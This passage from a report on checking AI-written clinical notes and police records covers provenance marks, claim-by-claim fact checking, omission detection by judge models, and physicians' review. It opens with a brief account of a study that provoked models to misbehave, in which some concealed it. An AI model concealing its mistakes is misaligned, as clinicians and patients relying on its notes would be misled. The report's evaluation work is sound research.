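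A confession could help a clinician check a scribe's note by identifying examination findings that were not in the transcript. But it would leave out any mistake the model had not detected. OpenAI also chose tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the 4.4 per cent figure does not predict how often a scribe would conceal something in a clinic. A hospital would still need the transcript and the draft to check whether the confession was complete.

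### Content credentials and marking duties

Other systems attach information about origin to the text or file itself. Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) describes the standard as binding signed claims about origin and editing history to digital content. The signature lets a reader check who signed those claims and whether anyone has altered them since, but it does not show that the claims are true.

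Such credentials could hold much of a PROV record, including which program produced a draft and what edits followed. But they are easier to keep with a photograph than with prose, because an officer who copies a paragraph from one program into another does not copy the file's credentials.

A watermark is a pattern in the wording of the text itself. While generating the text, the program uses a secret key to make certain words slightly more likely, and a detector with the key can later find the pattern. The watermark can survive copying, though heavy editing or paraphrase may weaken it.

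Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to give the output a machine-readable mark showing that it is artificial. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed that year gives systems already on the market by then a few more months. It does not cover tools that only help with standard editing, or uses that the law authorises for investigating crime, so some police software may be exempt. Under a separate rule, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

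A mark under these rules establishes that a machine produced the text, but not that the source record supports any sentence in it. The invented examination in the note about the rash and the supported line about fever could both carry a valid watermark and valid credentials. A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since the program may not have added one or an editor may have removed it. Marking therefore helps with only the first of the four rows in the table above, whether a model helped.

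### Arithmetic with a traceable path

Belay's paper, from August 2026, asks whether generated text could carry evidence of how the model reached its answer. He calls this computational provenance and tests it in small models built to do one kind of arithmetic. Each problem has four numbers, a, b, c and d, from 0 to 15. The model must calculate

z₁ = (a + b) mod 16

z₂ = (z₁ + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

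answer = z₃ mod 8

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. Belay built the models so that every answer has to pass through z₂ and z₃.

The last step takes z₃ mod 8, so different intermediate values can give the same answer. With the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 1, the model gets z₂ = 4, z₃ = 5 and an answer of 5. Belay then reruns the problem but replaces z₂ with 12. This changes z₃ to 13, but the answer is still 5, so a reader who saw only the answers could not distinguish the two runs.

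Trusted software observes z₂ during each run and stores it with a code, computed from a secret key, that would reveal any later change. The verified value then affects the wording of a short report, which has 24 places where the program chooses among eight interchangeable words, such as "Here", "Now" and "Presently". Each possible value of z₂ makes a different half of those words slightly more likely. A detector combines eight reports from the same run and works out which value fits the pattern of word choices.

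The whole process worked for all 128 pairs of runs in an open test and for another 128 pairs that Belay had sealed in advance. Every pair also passed when he repeated both tests with a second type of model, a small transformer. The two runs in a pair had the same prompt, answer and random draws, so the difference in wording must have come from the difference in z₂.

This is a proof of concept on a task far simpler than writing a clinical note. Belay knew which internal state to look for because he had designed the model around it. When he trained three transformers on the answers alone, all three solved every problem, but simple classifiers applied at 20 places inside one of them could not reliably recover z₂. The best classifier was right 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. Nobody knows what the equivalent of z₂ would be in a model that includes or omits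 amoxicillin when it writes a clinical note.

The method also requires trusting the software that observes the state and whoever holds the key. Belay has not tested whether the pattern survives editing. He points out that an authenticated file stored with the text would be simpler and stronger wherever someone can keep one. Police forces and hospitals can keep such files, and they could start with the transcript and the draft.

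## Checking the statements in a text

A hospital that keeps the transcript of a consultation can have a program check the note against it. The program splits the note into claims and searches the transcript for passages relevant to each one, as it would to add links. A judge model then decides whether those passages support, contradict or do not address the claim, and the program counts the verdicts.

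Much of this comes from *FActScore* (2023), in which Min and colleagues scored long answers by their "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. If y is the text and C is the source used to check it, the score is

f(y) = claims in y that C supports / all claims in y

A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answers, so refusals do not count against it.

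*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a claim is beyond reasonable dispute, every claim is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. None of these holds for clinical records. In the scribe audit, changing only the reviewers' instructions multiplied the error count by more than eight. A wrong dose matters more than a wrong date, and hospital notes often repeat or contradict one another.

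### Scoring the note about the rash

On the original five-sentence note, the procedure gives these verdicts:

| Sentence | Closest passage in the transcript | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Three-day itchy rash on the left forearm | The patient's description | Supported |
| S2: Examination shows a raised red rash | The clinician says that she cannot examine the patient | Contradicted |
| S3: Caused by new washing powder | The patient's guess | Partly supported |
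| S4: No fever or breathlessness | The patient's answers | Supported |
| S5: Told to call back if breathless or if the lips swell | The clinician's advice | Supported |

The score is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Splitting the sentences further gives the same note a different score. S1 makes three claims (where the rash is, how long it has lasted and that it itches), S3 makes one, and the others make two each. The transcript supports seven of these ten claims, so the score becomes 70 per cent.

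The repaired note drops S2 and turns S3 back into the patient's guess. It scores 100 per cent, although it still leaves out the amoxicillin and the possible reaction to penicillin. A note that consisted only of "No fever" would also score 100 per cent. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts.

### A checker for hospital summaries

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure on summaries of hospital stays. The researchers used the records of 100 patients from a public, anonymised collection. Each record included a doctor's summary, and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a second summary from the other notes. The researchers split the summaries and the notes in two ways, into whole sentences and into single claims.

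For each statement, the program retrieved up to 50 facts from the patient's notes, and Llama chose one of three verdicts: supported, not supported or not addressed. "Not supported" covered partial support as well as contradiction. In one summary, Llama wrote that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The checker rejected this because the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason for the tube.

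Three clinicians, from a group of 25, gave their own verdicts on each of 13,290 statements, and the majority verdict became the answer key. (The final dataset, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, has 13,070.) The table shows the best results for the summaries that Llama wrote:

| Type of statement | Checker's agreement with the answer key | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
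|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

In the version published in *NEJM AI*, the best result rose to 93.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 92.3 to 94.0), according to Fox and colleagues. That version also tested judge models from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Many stronger models have appeared since, so a checker built today might do better.

The preprint's abstract compares 92.7 per cent with 88.5 per cent and suggests that the checker is better than the average clinician. But the first figure is for sentences and the second is for single claims. The two columns also measure different things. When two clinicians disagree, either may have made the mistake, whereas a majority vote removes many individual mistakes. Suppose that there are two possible verdicts, that each clinician is right with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent.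 Two clinicians then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 84.7 per cent implies that q is about 0.92, and agreement of 88.5 per cent implies about 0.94. On this rough calculation, the checker did about as well as a typical clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims.

High agreement is also easy to reach when most claims are supported. In the paper's example summary, the checker found 27 of 30 claims supported. A program that approved every claim would have agreed with 90 per cent of those verdicts while finding no faults.

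The answer key is least reliable for the statements it marks as unsupported. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31 to 34 per cent of the time. The rate would be almost the same if the three clinicians had split two to one on every such statement, because one pair in three would agree. Selecting statements this way favours disagreement, but the low agreement still means that many of the faults in the key are ones that a clinician disputed.

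The checker did worse on the doctors' own summaries. Even when Chung and colleagues merged the two negative verdicts, its verdicts matched the key on only about 79 per cent of statements. The doctors had spoken to patients and read notes that were missing from the collection, so the checker could not confirm some of what they wrote. For the same reason, it might flag corrections that a clinician made to a scribe's draft from memory.

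Fox and colleagues tested judge models on clinical notes with known faults. The judges separated notes with added or altered content from clean ones with scores of 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. They were much worse at detecting omissions.

### Checking events against police video

Video may show whether a man raised his fist, which a transcript cannot confirm. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested whether AI descriptions of body-camera footage match the pictures and sound. They collected 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces, 118 minutes in total. Four systems listed the events in each recording, with start and end times, and transcribed the speech. GPT-5 then sorted the events into 16 types, such as handcuffing or a roadside search, without adding or removing any.

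A judge model from outside the group under test received the recording and one event at a time, and decided whether the footage supported the event. The unsupported-event rate is

U = unsupported events / all reported events

A system can lower U by reporting less, so Mustafa and Husain read U alongside an F1 score, which compares the reported events with a list that two people corrected.

| System | Unsupported events | F1 for events | Speech not matched to the right speaker |
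|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 13.6% | 63.1 | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 60.6 | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 52.0 | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 49.7 | 47.6% |

The gap between the first two systems is too small to mean much in 27 recordings. The speaker errors may be more serious than the unsupported events, because the record could attribute a real threat to the wrong person. All four systems did badly on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, with F1 scores between 37.8 and 49.7. Most of the footage came from news outlets, so some of these incidents may have been in the models' training data.

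To test the judge, two people labelled 100 of the events without seeing its verdicts. They found 75 supported and 25 unsupported, counting partial support and uncertainty as unsupported. The judge gave the same answer on 96. It wrongly rejected three of the 75 and wrongly accepted one of the 25, an error rate of 4 per cent in both groups. If those rates held for all the events, the true rate p for the best system would satisfy

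0.96p + 0.04(1 − p) = 0.136

which gives about 10 per cent. About a quarter of the events that the judge flagged would then be false alarms. This is only an estimate, because the 100 events were not a representative sample.

No police force has used these video systems. Mustafa and Husain recommend that a person check every output against the footage before the output enters a record. They accept that this may move the work of reviewing footage rather than reduce it.

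### Faults in splitting and searching

A claim can change meaning when a program separates it from its sentence. One of Llama's summaries listed several tests, such as a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of various conditions, including an infection around the eye. The program extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which is nonsense because that test cannot examine the eye.

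One remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds missing context after splitting. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) first makes the sentence self-contained, then identifies the relationships within it and splits it. Rewriting can also turn fragments into checkable statements. In the doctors' summaries, 19.8 per cent of whole sentences were instructions, questions, fragments or too vague to judge. When Llama rewrote the same text as single claims, the share fell to 0.4 per cent.

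Yet the checker agreed with clinicians more often on sentences than on claims. That comparison is not quite fair, because the checker retrieved sentences to check sentences and claims to check claims, and a sentence holds about 2.2 times as much information as a claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compares checking with and without splitting more directly. On one dataset, splitting claims raised F1 by about 6 points out of 100 when each part came with its own matching evidence, but made almost no difference when the parts came with the evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, adding unreliable parts without matching evidence lowered the score by nearly 7 points.

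If a claim depends on several passages and the search finds only one of them, the judge may reject a sound claim. Chung and colleagues mainly addressed this by retrieving more facts. With their most elaborate search method and the two negative verdicts merged, agreement on single claims rose from 72.1 per cent with 5 facts to 89.3 per cent with 50. It was still rising at 50, the most their hardware could handle. A consultation transcript is usually short enough for the judge to read in full, so no search is needed.

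A search can also find a passage that supports a claim and miss a later one that overturns it. For example, the clinician who proposed a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace did say words that would support "thumb splint given". *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its program looks for passages that answer separate questions about a claim, such as who, what and when, and then scores them again against the whole claim. The second scoring restores context lost in splitting the claim, but according to the paper, it does not solve cases where hidden context overturns a passage that seems to support the claim.

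### Errors in the source record

A checker treats the source record as true. If the scribe mistranscribes the drug name "nebivolol" as "reports no fun", a checker with only the transcript will approve a note that repeats the phrase. Hospital records have a similar problem, because a mistaken diagnosis can remain in old notes after a later note corrects it.

Adding dates could help a judge rely on the later note. On single claims, agreement was 89.3 per cent when Chung and colleagues listed the retrieved facts with their dates, and 86.6 per cent when they ranked them by relevance without dates. On sentences, agreement was slightly lower with dates (92.1 against 92.8 per cent), and the researchers concluded that the judge made little use of order or time. Searching only the notes from the current admission is a cruder way to avoid outdated entries. It lowered agreement on claims from 89.3 to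 84.1 per cent, presumably because older notes contain medical history needed to check the claims. Neither comparison measured errors from outdated notes separately, so a method that didn't improve agreement overall might still reduce those errors.

Checking statements against the original recording, as in the police study, avoids transcription errors. But the camera shows the scene from the officer's position, and the publisher may have trimmed the footage. Mustafa and Husain warn that a supported event is faithful to the recording, "not necessarily to what happened".

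### When the judge makes the writer's mistakes

In the preprint, Llama wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims. Chung and colleagues gave it different instructions for each job, but its training was the same. If a model has learned to associate two conditions, it may add one to a summary because the other is in the notes, and then accept the addition as a reasonable inference when it judges the claims.

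One possible remedy is to use a judge from another family of models, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. In the scribe audit, adding a second family and a tiebreaker changed the share of errors upheld by only one percentage point. That result doesn't show whether the two families make the same mistakes, because the share can stay the same while the judgments become more or less accurate.

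A better test compares the judge's verdicts with people's, but it needs plenty of faulty statements. The judge in the police study missed one of 25 unsupported events, so it could plausibly miss as many as one in five (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 19.5 per cent). For good evidence that a judge misses fewer than 5 per cent of faults, a hospital would need to test it on at least 60 faulty statements, and the judge would have to catch every one. A judge that missed 5 per cent would still catch all 60 about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

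If one statement in ten is faulty, people would have to check about 600 statements to find 60. The clinicians in the hospital study took about two and a half minutes per verdict, so checking 600 would take one person roughly 24 hours. Planting errors in sound notes would be quicker, but the planted errors might not include the ones the writer and the judge share.

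## Checking for what is missing

A judge model has to start from the transcript to detect that the repaired note about the rash leaves out the amoxicillin. Language models have been surprisingly bad at noticing what is missing from a text, even in material much simpler than a consultation.

### Missing lines of verse

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models two copies of a text, one complete and one with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The task required no judgment about what mattered, and an ordinary file-comparison program could have done it instantly.

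The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2 per cent. It scored 95.4 on the numbers and 30.9 on the code, where no model scored above 40. The models tested date from early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

In a control experiment, the researchers inserted stray lines from *Harry Potter* into poems and code, about as often as they had removed lines before, and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5 per cent on the poems and at least 86.2 per cent on the code. Their scores for finding missing lines were 56.9 per cent lower on average. The length of the texts and the number of changes therefore can't explain why the models had difficulty finding missing lines.

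Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism. To decide what to write next, a model compares a query, q, with a key, k, for each token in its input. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight it gives to token j is

weight on j = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

An inserted line has keys that can attract a large attention weight. A deleted line leaves no keys in the second copy, so the model has to find a line in the first copy that matches nothing in the second. When the researchers put a marker such as "missing line" in each gap, scores rose by 35.7 per cent on average. This fits their explanation, but the marker also shows where every gap is, which would make the task easier under almost any explanation.

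Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging for clinical notes, where the reader may need to find one missing allergy.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason, independent of how attention works, why omissions are harder to detect than additions. A reviewer can challenge an added item by looking at it, but to notice a missing item, the reviewer must first think of it, which is the same work as writing the list. When the researchers planted errors in answer keys, models detected additions six to seven times as often as omissions.

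They also gave models short lists of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.77 when it judged one word at a time, but only 0.48 when it had to write out all the words that fitted. Those models answered without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, the gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 shrank from 0.26 to 0.01, apparently because the model could go through the words one by one. If the same holds for clinical notes, a judge should do better when it has a list of facts to look for and enough room to check each one.

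### Notes with one known fault

Fox and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in a study released alongside their census of scribes. They needed notes that were certain to be missing a particular fact. They could not use clinicians' own notes as the answer key, because all 98 that they audited, from two public collections of simulated consultations, differed materially from their transcripts. The British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies and the American notes 7.1.

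So they built the key from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further checks looked for unsupported, trivial or missing items.
2. The researchers used the list to correct the existing note, which became the intact version.
3. They made a copy with one fact removed, or with one statement added or altered.
4. Models from different companies checked that the change had worked and that the note still read naturally.

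Removing a fact was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the final check. The finished set has 500 pairs, of which 298 contain an omission and 202 contain an addition or alteration. Five omission pairs came from consultations that the researchers had used to develop prompts, so the main results are based on the other 495 pairs and their 112 intact notes.

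The lists of facts are somewhat longer than a clinician would write, and a concise note can properly omit some of them. No outside clinician has confirmed that these omissions would count as failures in practice. The study measures only whether judges notice that a fact is missing.

### Judging with and without the intact note

There are two ways to score a judge on these pairs. In the first, the judge scores both notes, and the researchers count how often the flawed one gets the lower score:

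discrimination = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

One of the judges scored the flawed note lower in 27 per cent of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63 per cent. Its discrimination was therefore 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585, compared with 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

A hospital has only one version of a note, which the judge either flags or passes without an intact copy for comparison. The second way of scoring therefore uses both the share of notes with an omission that the judge flags and the share of intact notes that it flags by mistake. A judge that flags 40 per cent of notes with an omission is nearly useless if it also flags 35 per cent of intact ones.

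The researchers tried eight simple designs for the judge, one for each combination of three choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once, or eight times with the answers combined. All eight designs used the same model from OpenAI's GPT family, with reasoning turned off.

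Discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Without the twin, the best of the eight flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged over 40 per cent of the notes with an omission, but also about 32 per cent of the intact ones. People may not have the same weakness, since physicians in another study caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

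### Remedies that failed

Telling the judge to look for omissions raised discrimination by about 0.05 on average across the eight designs. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no helped by about the same amount, and asking eight times helped a little less. These changes mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds or fewer of both.

Fox and colleagues also tested the judge that their company, Composo, runs for its customers. Its instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4 to 13.1 per cent, while adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6 per cent. The judge flagged 12.1 per cent of intact notes with all three wordings, so the added instruction was the only change of wording that improved detection with no apparent rise in false alarms. But discrimination was still only 0.556, and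 the researchers regard a false-alarm rate above 10 per cent as too high for practical use.

Then they used a program called GEPA to rewrite the instructions. It runs a prompt on examples, uses an account of the mistakes to write a new version, and keeps that version if the score improves. The most promising prompt scored 5.2 points higher on discrimination than the original on the 20 consultations used to choose between versions. It scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 consultations that GEPA had not used, so testing only on the first 20 would have wrongly suggested an improvement.

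DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for medical chatbots in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. They asked three models to judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete, and compared the verdicts with ratings based on clinicians' annotations. The judges ranked an incomplete answer below a complete one 49 to 66 per cent of the time, excluding one set-up that had the answer key built into it. To catch 90 per cent of the incomplete answers, a clinician would have had to read at least 90 per cent of all the answers. Worked examples and more detailed rubrics led some judges to flag many more answers, but the best ranking result with worked examples was only 64 per cent.

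Even when a model judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6 per cent of the time. In one case the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the model flagged the lack of warning signs such as pre-eclampsia. These judges had no transcript to check a chatbot's answer against, so they had to work out what a good answer would contain. That is harder than comparing a note with a conversation, which may partly explain the low scores.

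### Listing the facts and checking each one

A judge asked whether anything is missing from a note has nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues tried two methods that turn this question into many specific ones, such as whether the note records that the patient may have reacted to penicillin as a child. The judge can answer each of these by reading the note.

The first is a pipeline of separate steps. A model lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A second step drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge then decides whether the note contains each remaining fact. If any fact graded critical is missing, the pipeline flags the note and names the fact.

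The second method is a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check them. GEPA generated this prompt during an early search, in which the judge had no reasoning budget, and it performed badly. It became useful once the judge had a reasoning budget. The judge then gave most intact notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

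| Method | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% | not compared here |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both methods did better on the most serious omissions. The pipeline caught 39.7 per cent of those graded critical and the single prompt 58.9 per cent. But the single prompt returns only a number, so someone still has to find out what is missing. The pipeline is poor at detecting false statements, because adding one to a note removes none of the facts on the list. A hospital that used it would need a second judge to check for unsupported statements.

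The list accounts for only part of the improvement. In a smaller test, the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score. Discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634, whereas a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. With reasoning but no list, the ordinary judge reached 0.670.

The pipeline caught more omissions by applying the rule about critical facts to its verdicts than by flagging notes whose coverage of the listed facts fell below a cut-off. In the smaller test, at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1 per cent, the rule caught 20.6 per cent of omissions and the cut-off caught 7.6 per cent. Any coverage cut-off poorly separates intact notes from notes with an omission, because missing one of 38 listed facts lowers coverage by only 1/38, or 2.6 percentage points. Intact notes averaged 95.3 per cent coverage, and notes with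 an omission averaged 92.9 per cent.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Fox and colleagues build such judges commercially and designed the pipeline they recommend, although they have released their prompts and the judges' verdicts on the test pairs. They also chose the rule for each method after seeing some of its results. This seems to have made little difference for the pipeline, since it caught 27.8 per cent of omissions in the consultations they had not used to choose the rule.

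A more serious worry is that the pipeline resembles the test. Both begin by having a model list the facts in a transcript, so the pipeline might do well because both use the same definition of a fact. The researchers reply that a cruder version, with separately written prompts and a different model to extract the facts, scored 0.801 on omissions in the smaller test, about the same as the pipeline. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without identifying the judges. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, but was also one of the paper's authors.

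The results also depend on the judge model. The researchers repeated two of the simple designs with a model from Google's Gemini family. Discrimination was 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. Both designs were still worse at detecting omissions, but the better one could now detect some in single notes. It flagged about 20 per cent of them, with a false alarm rate between 0.9 and 3.6 per cent. Google's service doesn't let users turn reasoning off completely, which may explain part of the difference.

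### A thousand notes

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 154 of them have an omission, the rate the census found. Suppose also that the other 846 are sound and that both methods perform as they did on the constructed pairs.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission, flagged | 38 | 57 |
| Sound notes, flagged | 23 | 52 |
| All flagged notes | 61 | 109 |
| Notes with an omission, not flagged | 116 | 97 |

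A clinician would find an omission in about 62 per cent of the notes flagged by the pipeline and 52 per cent of those flagged by the single prompt. That is enough to justify rereading them, especially with the pipeline, which also identifies the fact to look for.

The unflagged notes are a bigger problem. The pipeline leaves 939 notes unflagged, and 116 of them (12.4 per cent) have an omission. For the single prompt, the figure is 97 of 891 (10.9 per cent). Before any checking, 15.4 per cent of notes had an omission. A clinician who stopped reading unflagged notes carefully would be relying on a very small reduction in risk.

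The calculation also assumes that the clinic's notes resemble the constructed ones, but real notes were quite different. Fox and colleagues ran three of the judges on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. The census had verified an omission in 87 of these notes, and the other 174 had no verified fault of any kind.

| Method | Omissions detected: constructed, then real notes | False alarms: constructed, then real notes |
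|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 8.3%, 29.9% | 6.5%, 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6%, 51.7% | 2.7%, 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9%, 85.1% | 6.2%, 44.2% |

With the rates from real notes, the single prompt would flag about 505 of the clinic's 1,000 notes, 374 of them supposedly sound. The main reason is that a real note tends to be a little incomplete throughout, while a constructed note lacks one fact. The pipeline marked 2.0 facts as missing per real note, compared with 1.1 per constructed note. The single prompt gave a perfect 10 to only 56 per cent of the real notes without a verified fault, so it was no longer sensible to flag every note that scored below 10.

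Some of these false alarms may be correct. The census counted only faults that survived a strict review, so a note with no omission in the census may still lack something a clinician would want. The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them a flag appeared to name the same fact as the census.

A clinic can set a new cut-off using its own notes. When the researchers lowered the single prompt's cut-off from 10 to 8, it caught 32.2 per cent of the verified omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 per cent. In the clinic's 1,000 notes, that would mean about 50 correct flags and 44 false ones. But the researchers chose the new cut-off on the same notes they tested it on, so it might perform worse on new notes. One cut-off may also not suit every product, since the single prompt's original false-alarm rate ranged from 30 to 71 per cent across the three scribes.

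### A fact removed in one place and kept in another

Suppose a fuller version of the rash note records the childhood reaction under "Allergies", and the plan includes "Avoid penicillins in view of childhood reaction". If someone deletes the "Allergies" entry, a judge checking whether the note records the reaction will still find it in the plan and pass the note.

The test set has 57 omissions of this kind, and the pipeline caught none of them. The single prompt caught four (7 per cent), which is about the same as its false-alarm rate. All the simple judges failed too. Across the whole collection, including pairs outside the main results, the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases.

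It is debatable whether this is an omission, since a doctor who reads the whole note will learn about the reaction. But many people go straight to one heading, and a pharmacist who looks only at "Allergies" would miss it. It seems better to call the fact misplaced, and to treat the error as serious when the reader is likely to check only the heading that lacks it.

One remedy could be for a judge to check whether the reaction is recorded under "Allergies", rather than anywhere in the note. Fox and colleagues propose checking coverage section by section but have not tried it. The checker would need to know which heading each fact belongs under, and templates differ between products. When the Gemini model checked the facts, the pipeline's discrimination on these cases rose to 0.636, which is some sign that the information is available to a judge. The rule about critical facts still caught none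 of these cases.

### Flags on the source

A program can mark the passages in the source that a note seems to have left out, rather than flagging the whole note. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score every source sentence on how important it is and how likely it is to be missing from the summary. The program marks a sentence when both scores are high enough. In the telephone call, the remark about amoxicillin should score high on both. Small talk about a holiday would be missing from the note but not important, so it would stay unmarked.

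The novelty is in how the researchers set the two cut-offs. For each document, they define the loss as

loss = important missing sentences left unmarked / all important missing sentences

The loss is zero if nothing important is missing. They then use documents with known answers to find cut-offs that keep the average loss below a target, such as 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. They have to choose both cut-offs together. If they set the importance cut-off first and added the other later, the second could remove sentences the first had correctly marked, and the guarantee would fail.

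The trial set therefore has a minimum size. Even if the program missed nothing in n documents, the p-value could be no lower than (1 − 0.15)ⁿ. This first falls below 0.05 at n = 19, so a hospital with fewer than 19 labelled documents could not obtain the guarantee.

Across five kinds of medical text, the program marked between 89 and 92 per cent of the important missing sentences, but it also left a lot to read. In a typical consultation transcript, it marked about 15 of the 52 sentences. About 6 of the 52 were important omissions, so roughly one in three marked sentences would have been an important omission. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it marked 236 of about 359 source sentences, which would save a doctor little reading compared with going through the whole record.

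These detection rates can't be compared directly with the much lower ones of Fox and colleagues, because the two measure different things. Bedi and colleagues accept many false marks in order to miss few omissions, while the pipeline flags few notes and misses most omissions. The guarantee also covers only agreement with GPT-5, which supplied the known answers. On consultations, GPT-5 agreed with clinicians about omissions slightly less than two clinicians agreed with each other (F1 of 0.66 against 0.72). The guarantee is an average over documents like those in the trial set, so it gives no assurance about one patient's note or about notes from a new scribe.

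### Changing a fact and watching the summary

All these methods prompt a model for a judgment. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses a model's probabilities instead. It changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much less likely the summary becomes. ContextCite uses probabilities in a similar way, removing passages to find out which ones influenced a sentence.

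Changing "left forearm" to "right forearm" in the telephone transcript would make the repaired note a less likely summary, because "left" appears in the note. Changing "amoxicillin" to "ibuprofen" should hardly affect the note's probability, because neither drug appears in it. A small change in probability is therefore a sign that the note omits the changed detail.

For a summary S with T tokens and a source X, the average log-probability is

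ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

and the effect of replacing X with the altered source X′ is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a chosen fact and the other omitted it. Using one altered version of the source, four small open models separated the two kinds of summary with scores of 0.713 to 0.779, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging over up to three alterations raised the scores to between 0.764 and 0.825. The best method that only read the text scored 0.640.

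Two controls suggest that the chosen fact is responsible. When the researchers shuffled the alterations so that each summary got one meant for a different fact, the scores fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to chance. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, so carefully choosing a plausible substitute may not be necessary.

The third control gave much less favourable results. The researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning, which should not affect a measure of whether the summary includes it. The probabilities changed anyway, because a summary often borrows words from its source, and changing those words makes the summary less likely even if the meaning stays the same. When the researchers subtracted this effect, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The fair comparison is with the 0.713 to 0.779 from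 a single alteration, although the adjusted scores exclude four of the 80 pairs, which had no usable rewording. Much of the original signal seems to have come from shared wording.

This is a particular problem for clinical notes, which routinely replace a patient's words with medical terms. If a note says "pruritic", removing "itchy" from the transcript may have only a weak effect, so the method could report an omission where there is none. The method also needs access to a model's token probabilities, and somebody has to choose which facts to test. Karkehabadi and colleagues leave that choice outside their method, so the method could replace the checking step in a pipeline but not the step that lists the facts.

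## Human review in medicine, law and government

A person still has to act on a judge model's flag, and in most institutions the main check on a draft is a person who reads and signs it. Fox and colleagues describe the clinician's signature as the usual reassurance about medical scribes, and courts rely similarly on a lawyer's signature. The protection depends on how many faults the reader catches and whether reading the draft can reveal them.

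### Physicians who missed planted errors

Biro and colleagues, who audited two medical scribes, also tested reviewers directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington a simulated inbox of 18 messages from patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained significant faults:

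- a misspelled drug name;
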